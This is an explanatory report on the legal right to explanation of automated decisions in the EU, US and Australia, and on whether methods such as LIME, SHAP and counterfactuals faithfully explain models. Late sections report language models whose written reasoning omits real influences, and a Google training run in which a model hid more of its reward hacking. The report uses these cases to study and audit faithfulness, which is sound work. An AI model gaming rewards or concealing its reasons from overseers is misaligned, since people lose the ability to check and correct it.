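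The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to explain a credit profile by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In the earlier loan example, the applicant scored 8 against a threshold of 12. With no late payments, the score would have been 15 − 0 − 3 = 12, and the lender would have approved the loan. The lender could probably make its letter intelligible by naming income, late payments and debt as the factors and explaining that it would have approved the loan if there had been no late payments.

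It is less certain to help the applicant contest the refusal. Huang and Grote's case of the rejected job applicant shows that an employer can choose a true counterfactual about experience and leave out the one about race. The judgment does not specify which variations a controller must report. The Court presents the explanation as a means of contesting decisions, but the form it suggests may be better suited to recourse.

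The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, because a plausible account of some other calculation would not comply. The Court applied this to the two conflicting assessments, holding that if the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, the agency must explain how it reached the result that the phone operator used. The judgment does not adopt the expert's list as a minimum that every affected person must receive. People can check their own data through the general right of access, but a correct date of birth does not prove that the agency described its calculation truthfully. To check that, they will often depend on a data protection authority, which can obtain all the information it needs from a controller under the GDPR.

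### Trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both cited trade secrecy as a reason not to explain further.

The 2025 judgment replaces this with a procedure. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the controller's interests against the affected person's and decides how much that person may see.

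The weighing has to happen case by case, so no country can fix the result in advance. An Austrian provision removed the right of access, as a rule, wherever access would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules this out. Under the GDPR's preamble, secrecy should not lead to withholding all information.

This is a substantial change for deployers, which can no longer be the sole judges of their own secrecy claims. Affected people gain less, because the authority may examine a formula they never see, and they then have to trust the authority's reading of it. The Vienna court had asked what the person must receive at a minimum in that situation and proposed a detailed list, including each variable's influence on the score. The CJEU left that decision to the authority or court in each case.

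Under the GDPR, a person can take a dispute to the national data protection authority first or go directly to a court, which can also award compensation. The process can be slow even for someone who keeps winning, as it was for CK.

### The Uber fine

In the largest recent penalty in this area, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for unlawful automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that only Meta has received a larger fine.

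Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

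The authority fined Uber under Article 22 for leaving significant decisions to software without adequate human review, and under Article 13 for telling drivers too little about it. It did not base the fine on Article 15(1)(h), which entitled CK to an explanation on request. The case therefore shows that breaching the rules around explanation can be expensive, but not what a poor explanation would cost. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

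The law behind the fine may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a version of Article 22 that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*, a law firm's August briefing, that the European Parliament was still considering the package and that further negotiations were likely.

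### Consumer credit in the EU

Article 22 leaves out many decisions in which a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, because it contains the word "solely". The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 closes much of this gap for lending. Its rules apply through national laws from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros that are not secured on a home.

Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The directive gives the consumer a right to human intervention, which includes asking the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Under the same right, the consumer can express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the credit decision. A lender that rejects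 an application must tell the consumer if the assessment was automated.

The loan applicant with a score of 8 would therefore have a claim even if an employee had looked at the file and made the final decision, and would not need to prove that the employee usually followed the score. The lender reviews its own decision first. Consumers can then use the out-of-court procedures that the directive requires each country to provide, or go to court.

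### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit. Article 86 gives people affected by decisions in these areas, except critical infrastructure, a right to explanation.

The right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

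The duty in Article 86 differs in scope from the GDPR duty. An employer that uses software to rank applicants and then interviews them would have to explain what the ranking contributed and why the employer rejected the person, including any reasons that came from the interviewers. Babic and colleagues call for a justification of the decision, which is closer to this kind of explanation than to a description of an algorithm. But Article 86 gives no right to human review or to contest the decision, so the affected person has to rely on another law for that, such as the GDPR or employment law.

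It is unclear how much human judgement takes a decision outside Article 86. The article requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, whereas Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An employer that gave equal weight to the system's ranking and an interview might therefore be covered under the article's wording but exempt under the recital's. According to the draft Commission guidelines that Kowalski summarises, human involvement does not change whether the system itself is high-risk.

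The Act also lets providers, the companies that develop or supply AI systems, take an Annex III system outside the rules by classifying it as not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk and only perform, for example, a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether a system meets these conditions, so an applicant's right to an explanation may depend on a classification made by a company they have never dealt with.

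Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Fully automated decisions will mostly fall under the GDPR, and many loan refusals under the Consumer Credit Directive. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because of this overlap and because the article covers only high-risk systems. It will probably be used mainly in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, where people make decisions with AI advice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Recital 171 supports this reading by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

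Under Section 4 of Chapter IX, people who believe a deployer has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complaint is about compliance, and Article 86 does not require the authority to reconsider the deployer's decision.

### When Article 86 began to apply

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Many summaries call this a delay to the high-risk rules, so readers might think the right to explanation was postponed too.

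Article 86 applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because no clause of the amending regulation changes it or gives it a later date. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also shows the general date as unchanged.

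A deployer could still argue that it does not owe anyone an explanation yet. One argument is that Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6(2), the provision that makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

Deployers have a better argument under Article 111(2). The Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III start date "only if" the systems later undergo significant design changes. Every Annex III system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 would currently bind no deployer of such a system. After that date it would apply only to new or redesigned systems. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline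 of 2 August 2030.

However, the literal reading would leave Article 86 with almost no effect for sixteen months, although legislators chose not to postpone it. The European Union's recital on the grace period is mostly about sparing providers from recertifying unchanged products, which has little to do with explaining a decision to a job applicant. Both readings are defensible. Until a court chooses between them, an affected person has a safer claim under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, where either applies.

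### The United States

The American requirement that lenders give reasons is much older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply when a creditor refuses credit or takes certain other adverse actions, whether an employee or a model made the decision. The objection that explanation rules hold AI to a higher standard than people therefore does not apply here.

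A consumer lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state the specific reasons for an adverse decision or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low. The official commentary requires the lender to give the reasons it actually used. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repayment.

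The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In the loan example, the lender could list late payments and existing debt without mentioning points, the threshold or what would have changed the result. The applicant would learn less than from the counterfactual the CJEU suggested, but would get the reasons without having to sue.

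The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a creditor may not pick the closest item on the sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the law. The statute would still require specific reasons, and the commentary would still require accurate ones. Federal agencies enforce the Act, and applicants can sue for damages, but the Act does not give applicants a right to have a human reconsider their application.

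California's rules resemble the GDPR more closely. Regulations under its consumer privacy law apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system with a human reviewer falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

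California's regulations require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology. On request, businesses must explain the purpose, the logic that produced the output about that person, and how they used the output in the decision. People can often opt out, but a business can sometimes instead let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business can leave trade secrets out of its explanation without first submitting them to an authority that decides whether the person may see them, as a European controller must. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

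Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. In its original form, it required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision on matters such as jobs, housing or loans, how much the AI system contributed, and what data it used and where the data came from. Affected people could correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The legislature has since amended the Act, so the 2024 text is not a guide to deployers' current duties.

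### Australia

Australia imposes a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty also applies when a program does something substantially and directly related to such a decision, even if a person makes the final decision.

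The policy must describe the kinds of personal information and the kinds of decisions involved. Someone refused by an insurer could learn from the policy that software plays a part in such refusals, but the new duty does not entitle them to know why they were refused. The Australian Information Commissioner, who oversees the Privacy Act, can investigate a missing or inadequate disclosure.

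## How explanations are generated and whether they match the system

A lender that uses the three-figure formula can take the reasons for a decision directly from the formula. This is not possible with a large neural network, so lenders that use one usually rely on a post-hoc explanation. If the system is a language model, the lender may instead pass on reasons that the model writes itself.

The loan formula is still a good test of these methods because anyone can compare their results with the true calculation. The refused applicant has an income of 30, two late payments and a debt of 10, and scores 8, below the threshold of 12.

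### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME has four steps:

1. Generate many variations of the case. For a text, the software removes random words. For a loan application, it could change the income, the late payments and the debt.
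2. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model and π is the weighting by distance. L measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near the case, and Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of terms in the formula.

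LIME would recover the loan score's true weights of 0.5, −2 and −0.3 if it could use all three terms, because the formula is linear everywhere. It could fail if it were given only the decision, "approve" or "refuse", and not the score. If all the variations stayed close to the applicant, the lender's model would refuse them all, and the fitted formula would give every factor a weight of zero. Wider variations would include some approvals and produce different weights. Someone has to choose how wide the variations are, and the applicant will not know that choice.

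LIME can expose faults that a test score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The program correctly sorted 94 percent of posts outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group.

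Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can be so irregular, even near a single case, that no linear formula describes it faithfully. The software can estimate how well its formula fits the variations, and the researchers suggest showing users that estimate. A refused applicant would need the estimate to know how far to trust the explanation.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a feature attribution method based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one person and a base value, the output expected without any information about that person.

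The software starts from the base value, adds the person's inputs one at a time and notes how far each one moves the output. The size of a movement can depend on which inputs came before, so the method averages over all possible orders. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here *n* is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

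Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of adding up inputs' contributions that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these because its designers chose the settings by rule of thumb.

For a linear formula with independent inputs, each share is simply the weight multiplied by the distance from the average. A single reference applicant can stand in for the average. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 36, no late payments and a debt of 10, which gives a score of 18 − 0 − 3 = 15. The refused applicant's shortfall of 7 divides as follows:

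- income: 0.5 × (30 − 36) = −3
- late payments: −2 × (2 − 0) = −4
- debt: −0.3 × (10 − 10) = 0

The order of the changes makes no difference here because the formula only adds and subtracts. The result changes if the lender explains the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If the reference applicant's income is changed to 30, the score falls to 12, which is still an approval. If they are instead given two late payments, it falls to 11, which is a refusal. Whichever change comes first, the late payments turn the approval into a refusal, so they account for all of it and income accounts for none. The lender could truthfully report that income accounts for three of the seven missing points, or that it accounts for none of the refusal.

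Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every set of inputs. Three inputs form eight sets, but twenty form more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the computation is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. SHAP therefore estimates the values, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently. But borrowers' income and debt tend to rise together, so the estimate may use combinations of the two that hardly any borrower has.

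### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that does not imitate the model at all. It searches for a set of inputs *x′* that is as close as possible to the person's actual inputs *x* but leads to the desired output *y′*. The software minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and *d* is the distance between the two sets of inputs. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies across the data, and add up the results. This measure tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

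The refused applicant needs four more points. Raising income to 38 gives 19 − 4 − 3 = 12, which reverses the refusal, as does removing both late payments. Paying off the whole debt would raise the score only to 11, which is not enough. Anyone with access to the model can confirm these statements by entering the changed figures. This is an advantage over LIME, whose fitted formula may be only roughly right.

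However, the "closest" alternative depends on the scale. Suppose income typically varies by 8 among a lender's customers and late payments by 1. Raising income by 8 has a distance of 8 ÷ 8 = 1, and removing two late payments has a distance of 2, so the search selects the rise in income. Now suppose the same applicant goes to a lender that uses the same formula but whose customers all earn similar amounts, so that income varies by only 2. The same rise in income has a distance of 4, and the search selects the removal of late payments.

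Wachter and colleagues found large effects of this kind in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had earlier grades of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a simple measure of distance, the search returned grades of 5.3, which is outside the normal range, an exam score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. After the researchers adjusted for how much each input varied, the search left the grades unchanged, raised the exam score to 33.5 and again changed the student's race. Both results showed that the prediction depended on race.

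### Two true letters

The lender can now write either of two truthful letters to the applicant. It can say that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 38, or that it would have approved the loan if they had made no late payments. It would also have approved the loan if they had an income of 34 and one late payment.

Which letter the lender sends affects what the applicant can do. If the lender has mixed up the applicant's payment history with someone else's, the letter about late payments would reveal the mistake, while the letter about income would lead the applicant to look for better-paid work.

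Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that deployers gain a new kind of power because an explanation must omit most factors to be readable, and the deployer chooses which ones. A lender also chooses which outcome to explain. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, which earns the lender more, without mentioning what a cheaper loan would require.

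They also compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give. A search for the nearest alternative tends to pick factors that are easy to change, whereas principal reasons are supposed to be the ones that counted most against the applicant. A counterfactual can therefore hide the influence of race, as it could for Kenji, the rejected job applicant, and leave people believing that the result was within their control. Wachter and colleagues accept part of this criticism. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, that is evidence that race affected the decision, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race had no effect.

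### The choice of reference point

Lenders also have to choose how to identify the principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

The loan formula shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that applicants who only just passed have averages of 32 for income, 0.5 for late payments and 10 for debt, and that the averages for all applicants are 40, 1 and 10. The table gives the refused applicant's shortfall against each group and against the original reference applicant.

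| Compared with | Their score | Due to income | Due to late payments | Due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 15 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 12 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| All applicants | 15 | −5 | −2 | 0 |

If the lender gives only the most important reason, it will name late payments in the first two cases and income in the third. The reference applicant and the average of all applicants have the same score, so the total shortfall is 7 against either one and only the split differs. All three splits represent the formula accurately. An attribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with, so applicants cannot interpret it unless the lender tells them which comparison it used.

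### Instability

Two people with nearly identical files can receive very different explanations even when the prediction is the same, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, citing work from 2018. He regards this as an unavoidable result of using a simple model to approximate a complex one.

This can also happen with the loan formula. When the lender explained the decision rather than the score, the late payments got all the blame for the refusal. Suppose a second applicant has the same record but earns 100 less, which makes their income 29.9 in the formula. With that income, even the reference applicant would score only 11.95, so low income is enough for a refusal by itself. The late payments are also still enough by themselves. Whichever input comes first in the order gets the blame, and averaging over the orders gives half to each. Income's share therefore rises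 from zero to half because of a trivial difference in income between two applicants whom the lender refused.

The attribution for the score hardly changes, from −3 to −3.05. The jump therefore comes from explaining a yes-or-no decision with a sharp threshold, and this lender could avoid it by explaining the score instead. So Leonelli's claim is too broad for simple models. It is more plausible for models built from many decision trees, which contain large numbers of internal thresholds that nobody can remove.

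LIME's results can also be unstable because it generates its variations at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same applicant may not match. Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to this noise because it gives little weight to variations far from the original case. A deployer can test for instability by running LIME several times on the same applicant and seeing whether the main reasons change.

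### Disagreement between methods

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, give an example in which two explanation methods give opposite results for the effect of age. They trained a model to predict diabetes and looked at a 30-year-old with a glucose level of 99, whose predicted probability was 23.5 percent. According to both SHAP and their own method, Rule of Thumb, glucose did most to lower the probability. But age raised it according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

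The two methods define importance differently. SHAP measures how the output changes, on average, when an input moves from its mean to the person's value. Rule of Thumb measures how much someone who learned the person's age should revise their guess about the output. Both answers could be correct by their own definitions, but a patient told that their age counted against them will not be thinking about how each method defines importance. Rawal and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it is not evidence of how often such conflicts occur.

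Researchers cannot easily settle these disagreements by asking which explanation looks right. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations of a model that predicted the results of court appeals with passages that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is about chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. These scores are a reason to think people will find Rule of Thumb and SHAP more natural, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations match how the model works. The model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider important, and a faithful explanation would then have to differ from the annotators' choices.

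Auditors without access to a company's model often train a second model to copy its decisions and then explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues found that the explanations depended on which copy was used, so a company could dispute an unwelcome finding by producing another copy that supports a different finding.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a simplified model of a black box must be unfaithful to it, or at least that nobody can know it is faithful. They reason that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. This argument applies to claims to have explained a whole system, but an explanation can also describe one fact about a model without replacing it. For example, a single run of the model can confirm the statement "You would have been approved with an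 income of 38."

### Explanations that a deployer can shape

The lender in these examples has been selective but honest. A dishonest deployer could design a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases. By default, LIME uses 5,000 for each explanation and SHAP uses 500, according to Rawal and colleagues. Both methods rely on the model treating these cases as it treats real people.

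A lender could deliberately violate that assumption. Its software could check whether an application resembles a real one, score real applicants partly by their neighbourhood, and apply the three-figure formula to everything else. The explanation would then mostly describe the formula, and the staff who sent the letters might not know that anything was wrong. An auditor could still catch the lender by submitting realistic applications that differ only in neighbourhood.

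*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) extends the concern to counterfactuals. The search for a counterfactual moves step by step from a starting point and can settle on one that is not the closest, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. A developer who knows how the search works could influence where it ends.

The two kinds of shaping call for different legal responses. A lender with a hidden second formula would plainly violate the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", but one that picks the more convenient of two true counterfactuals might not. Barocas and colleagues propose that deployers should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. If a lender had to state its reference group, distance measure and rule for choosing among alternatives, an authority could recalculate the explanations in a sample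 of letters and check whether the lender had followed its rule.

### Stated reasoning

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from everything before it. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, so the passage can influence the answer. A model can also write an explanation afterwards, when the answer is already fixed. Either text may omit some of the influences on the answer. If the lender gave its files to a language model, the model might write that two late payments indicate a high risk. That could be a fair comment on the file even if the applicant's address had determined the model's answer.

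*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that written reasoning does not faithfully represent a model's computation. In some experiments, models reached correct answers after reasoning that made no sense to a reader. Users often don't see the original reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them summaries. These summaries can leave out parts of the reasoning, which can itself omit something that affected the answer.

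Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to do this. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. The ability makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence, though it does not prove that the model hides anything.

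Newer designs may make more of a model's computation hard to see. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual step-by-step sequence. The more a model reasons this way, the less of its reasoning its written steps can show, even if those steps are accurate.

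To measure whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need evidence of what influenced the answer other than the explanation itself. They can add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. They can also look for answers that show clear signs of a shortcut and count how many times the model wrote about the shortcut. The same checks could apply to driving models that give a reason as they brake.

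### Google's misplaced penalty

Google reported a measurement of the second kind in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was wrongly applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

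With the penalty, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which would look like success to someone reading only the text. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The details are in a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to the frequency of hacking-related words, not the number of shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model was taking roughly four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them by the end (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). It still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so the text had become much less reliable but not useless.

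In a similar run by Google, the grading process no longer had access to the model's thoughts, and the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the change in wording. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the tasks were not decisions about people, so the percentages may not carry over to a lending or hiring system. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

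A regulator could create the same pressure by grading explanations on their wording. Suppose it marks down hiring systems whose stated reasoning mentions a candidate's age, and a supplier trains its model to get better marks. The marks could improve because the model stopped using age, or because it kept inferring age from the graduation year but stopped mentioning it, and the regulator could not tell from the marks which had happened. Even without training on the grades, a supplier that tries several models and keeps the one whose explanations mention age least may select a model that uses age without saying so.

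Requirements for plain language carry less of this risk, because a writer can make a letter clearer without dropping a factor from it. The risk comes from rewarding explanations that don't mention an unwelcome reason. An authority could instead test whether age affects the rankings by submitting the same CVs with different graduation years. If the rankings change, the authority can penalise the supplier for using age, and if the stated reasoning never mentioned age, it also learns that the reasoning is unfaithful. The supplier then gains nothing by training its model not to mention age.

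## Whether explanations help people change or challenge decisions

Even a faithful explanation can leave an applicant with nothing useful to do. The loan applicant who scored 8 against a threshold of 12 can contest the refusal if it was wrong, or seek recourse if it was correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards. They call a refusal normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true probability of repaying is above the lender's threshold.

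They use the lender's standards because most disputes never reach a court. In a negotiation, an applicant who can show that the lender broke its own policy has an argument the lender will find hard to dismiss.

### Recourse advice from language models

Recourse advice is useful only if following it changes the decision. This is easy to check with the loan formula, where a higher income can make up for late payments. But with many eligibility rules, failing one is enough to disqualify an applicant.

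*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, received the rules and the application and wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit. This was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

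Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on such cases, using rules from seven systems, including food assistance, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal without changing what the person was asking for. The rules ran as small programs, so Arunkumar V could compute whether any set of cited facts passed. When a refusal has several independent reasons, an explanation must cite at least one fact from each to pass. In six of the seven systems, citing a single true reason was not enough in at least 95 percent of the refusals that had several reasons.

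On refusals with several reasons, the leading commercial models passed between 92 and 99 percent of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters passed between 44 and 97 percent, and smaller ones between 23 and 70 percent. The task became harder as the number of reasons grew, and the commercial models averaged 84 percent on refusals with four or more.

Checking whether an explanation is true does not catch this failure. Arunkumar V had three language models judge the explanations, and they rated between 84 and 89 percent of them highly for correctness. The best judge's correctness ratings ranked a passing explanation above a failing one only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work did so 97 percent of the time. A regulator who reviewed refusal letters only for accuracy would approve the one about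 the family's assets.

The test behind the pass rates is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even a change it does not suggest. When Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, applying their suggestions reversed the refusal in 17 to 21 percent of explanations. When 13 models, including two commercial ones, wrote directly to the applicant with no length limit, their advice worked as written in 8 to 56 percent of explanations.

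Asking a model to list every rule that caused the refusal helped more, raising the pass rate of the 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. A deployer can do better still by computing the full list of reasons from its own rules and leaving only the wording to the model. Three small models given that list passed 95 percent of the time on average.

The cases were invented and no applicant tried to follow the advice, so these are not failure rates for real benefit offices. Better-written explanations also cannot give every applicant recourse. In the test's three benefit programmes, 45 to 86 percent of refusals with several reasons depended on facts that an applicant cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. The only honest advice in those cases is that reapplying will not help, and Arunkumar V did not measure how often the models gave it.

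### Errors near the applicant

People need evidence that a decision was wrong to challenge it. Many scholars have expected explanations to provide this evidence by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a model they trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The model refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely, so the model must be making a mistake.

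Either the refusal or the approval at 1,382 could be the mistake, and the explanation does not show which, though the applicant will naturally conclude that it was the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods generally have this problem. Even when people's intuitions are right, a conflict with an explanation shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

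They illustrate this with an invented model that has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the lender approves above 0.5. The faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

Suppose the model gives an applicant at 0.2 an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses the loan. A counterfactual explanation could show that someone at 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and be approved. The two people are nearly the same, so intuition suggests that they should get the same decision. The approval is the mistake, because the true probability of repayment at 0.26 is only 0.26, so the applicant at 0.2 has found a real error but has no claim to a loan.

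LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, can show even less. For an applicant at 0.6, it would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises. A higher *x* actually makes repayment more likely, so the estimates in that region must be wrong. But the decisions there are all correct, because the model approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, and everyone above 0.5 should get a loan.

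Anchors, a third method, find conditions that are enough to settle the model's decision for similar cases. In the German data, a simpler model refused everyone who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. A refused applicant might object that people with good savings should get such loans. If so, the model treats some people wrongly, but this applicant may not be one of them. An applicant with good savings has a better argument, though its strength comes from the savings rather than the anchor.

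Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may come from irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

The German example is useful for illustrating the logic, but less representative of actual lenders. Freiesleben and colleagues let the model fit its training data too closely, and it classified 68 percent of test cases correctly. Since 70 percent of applicants in the data were good risks, a lender that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often.

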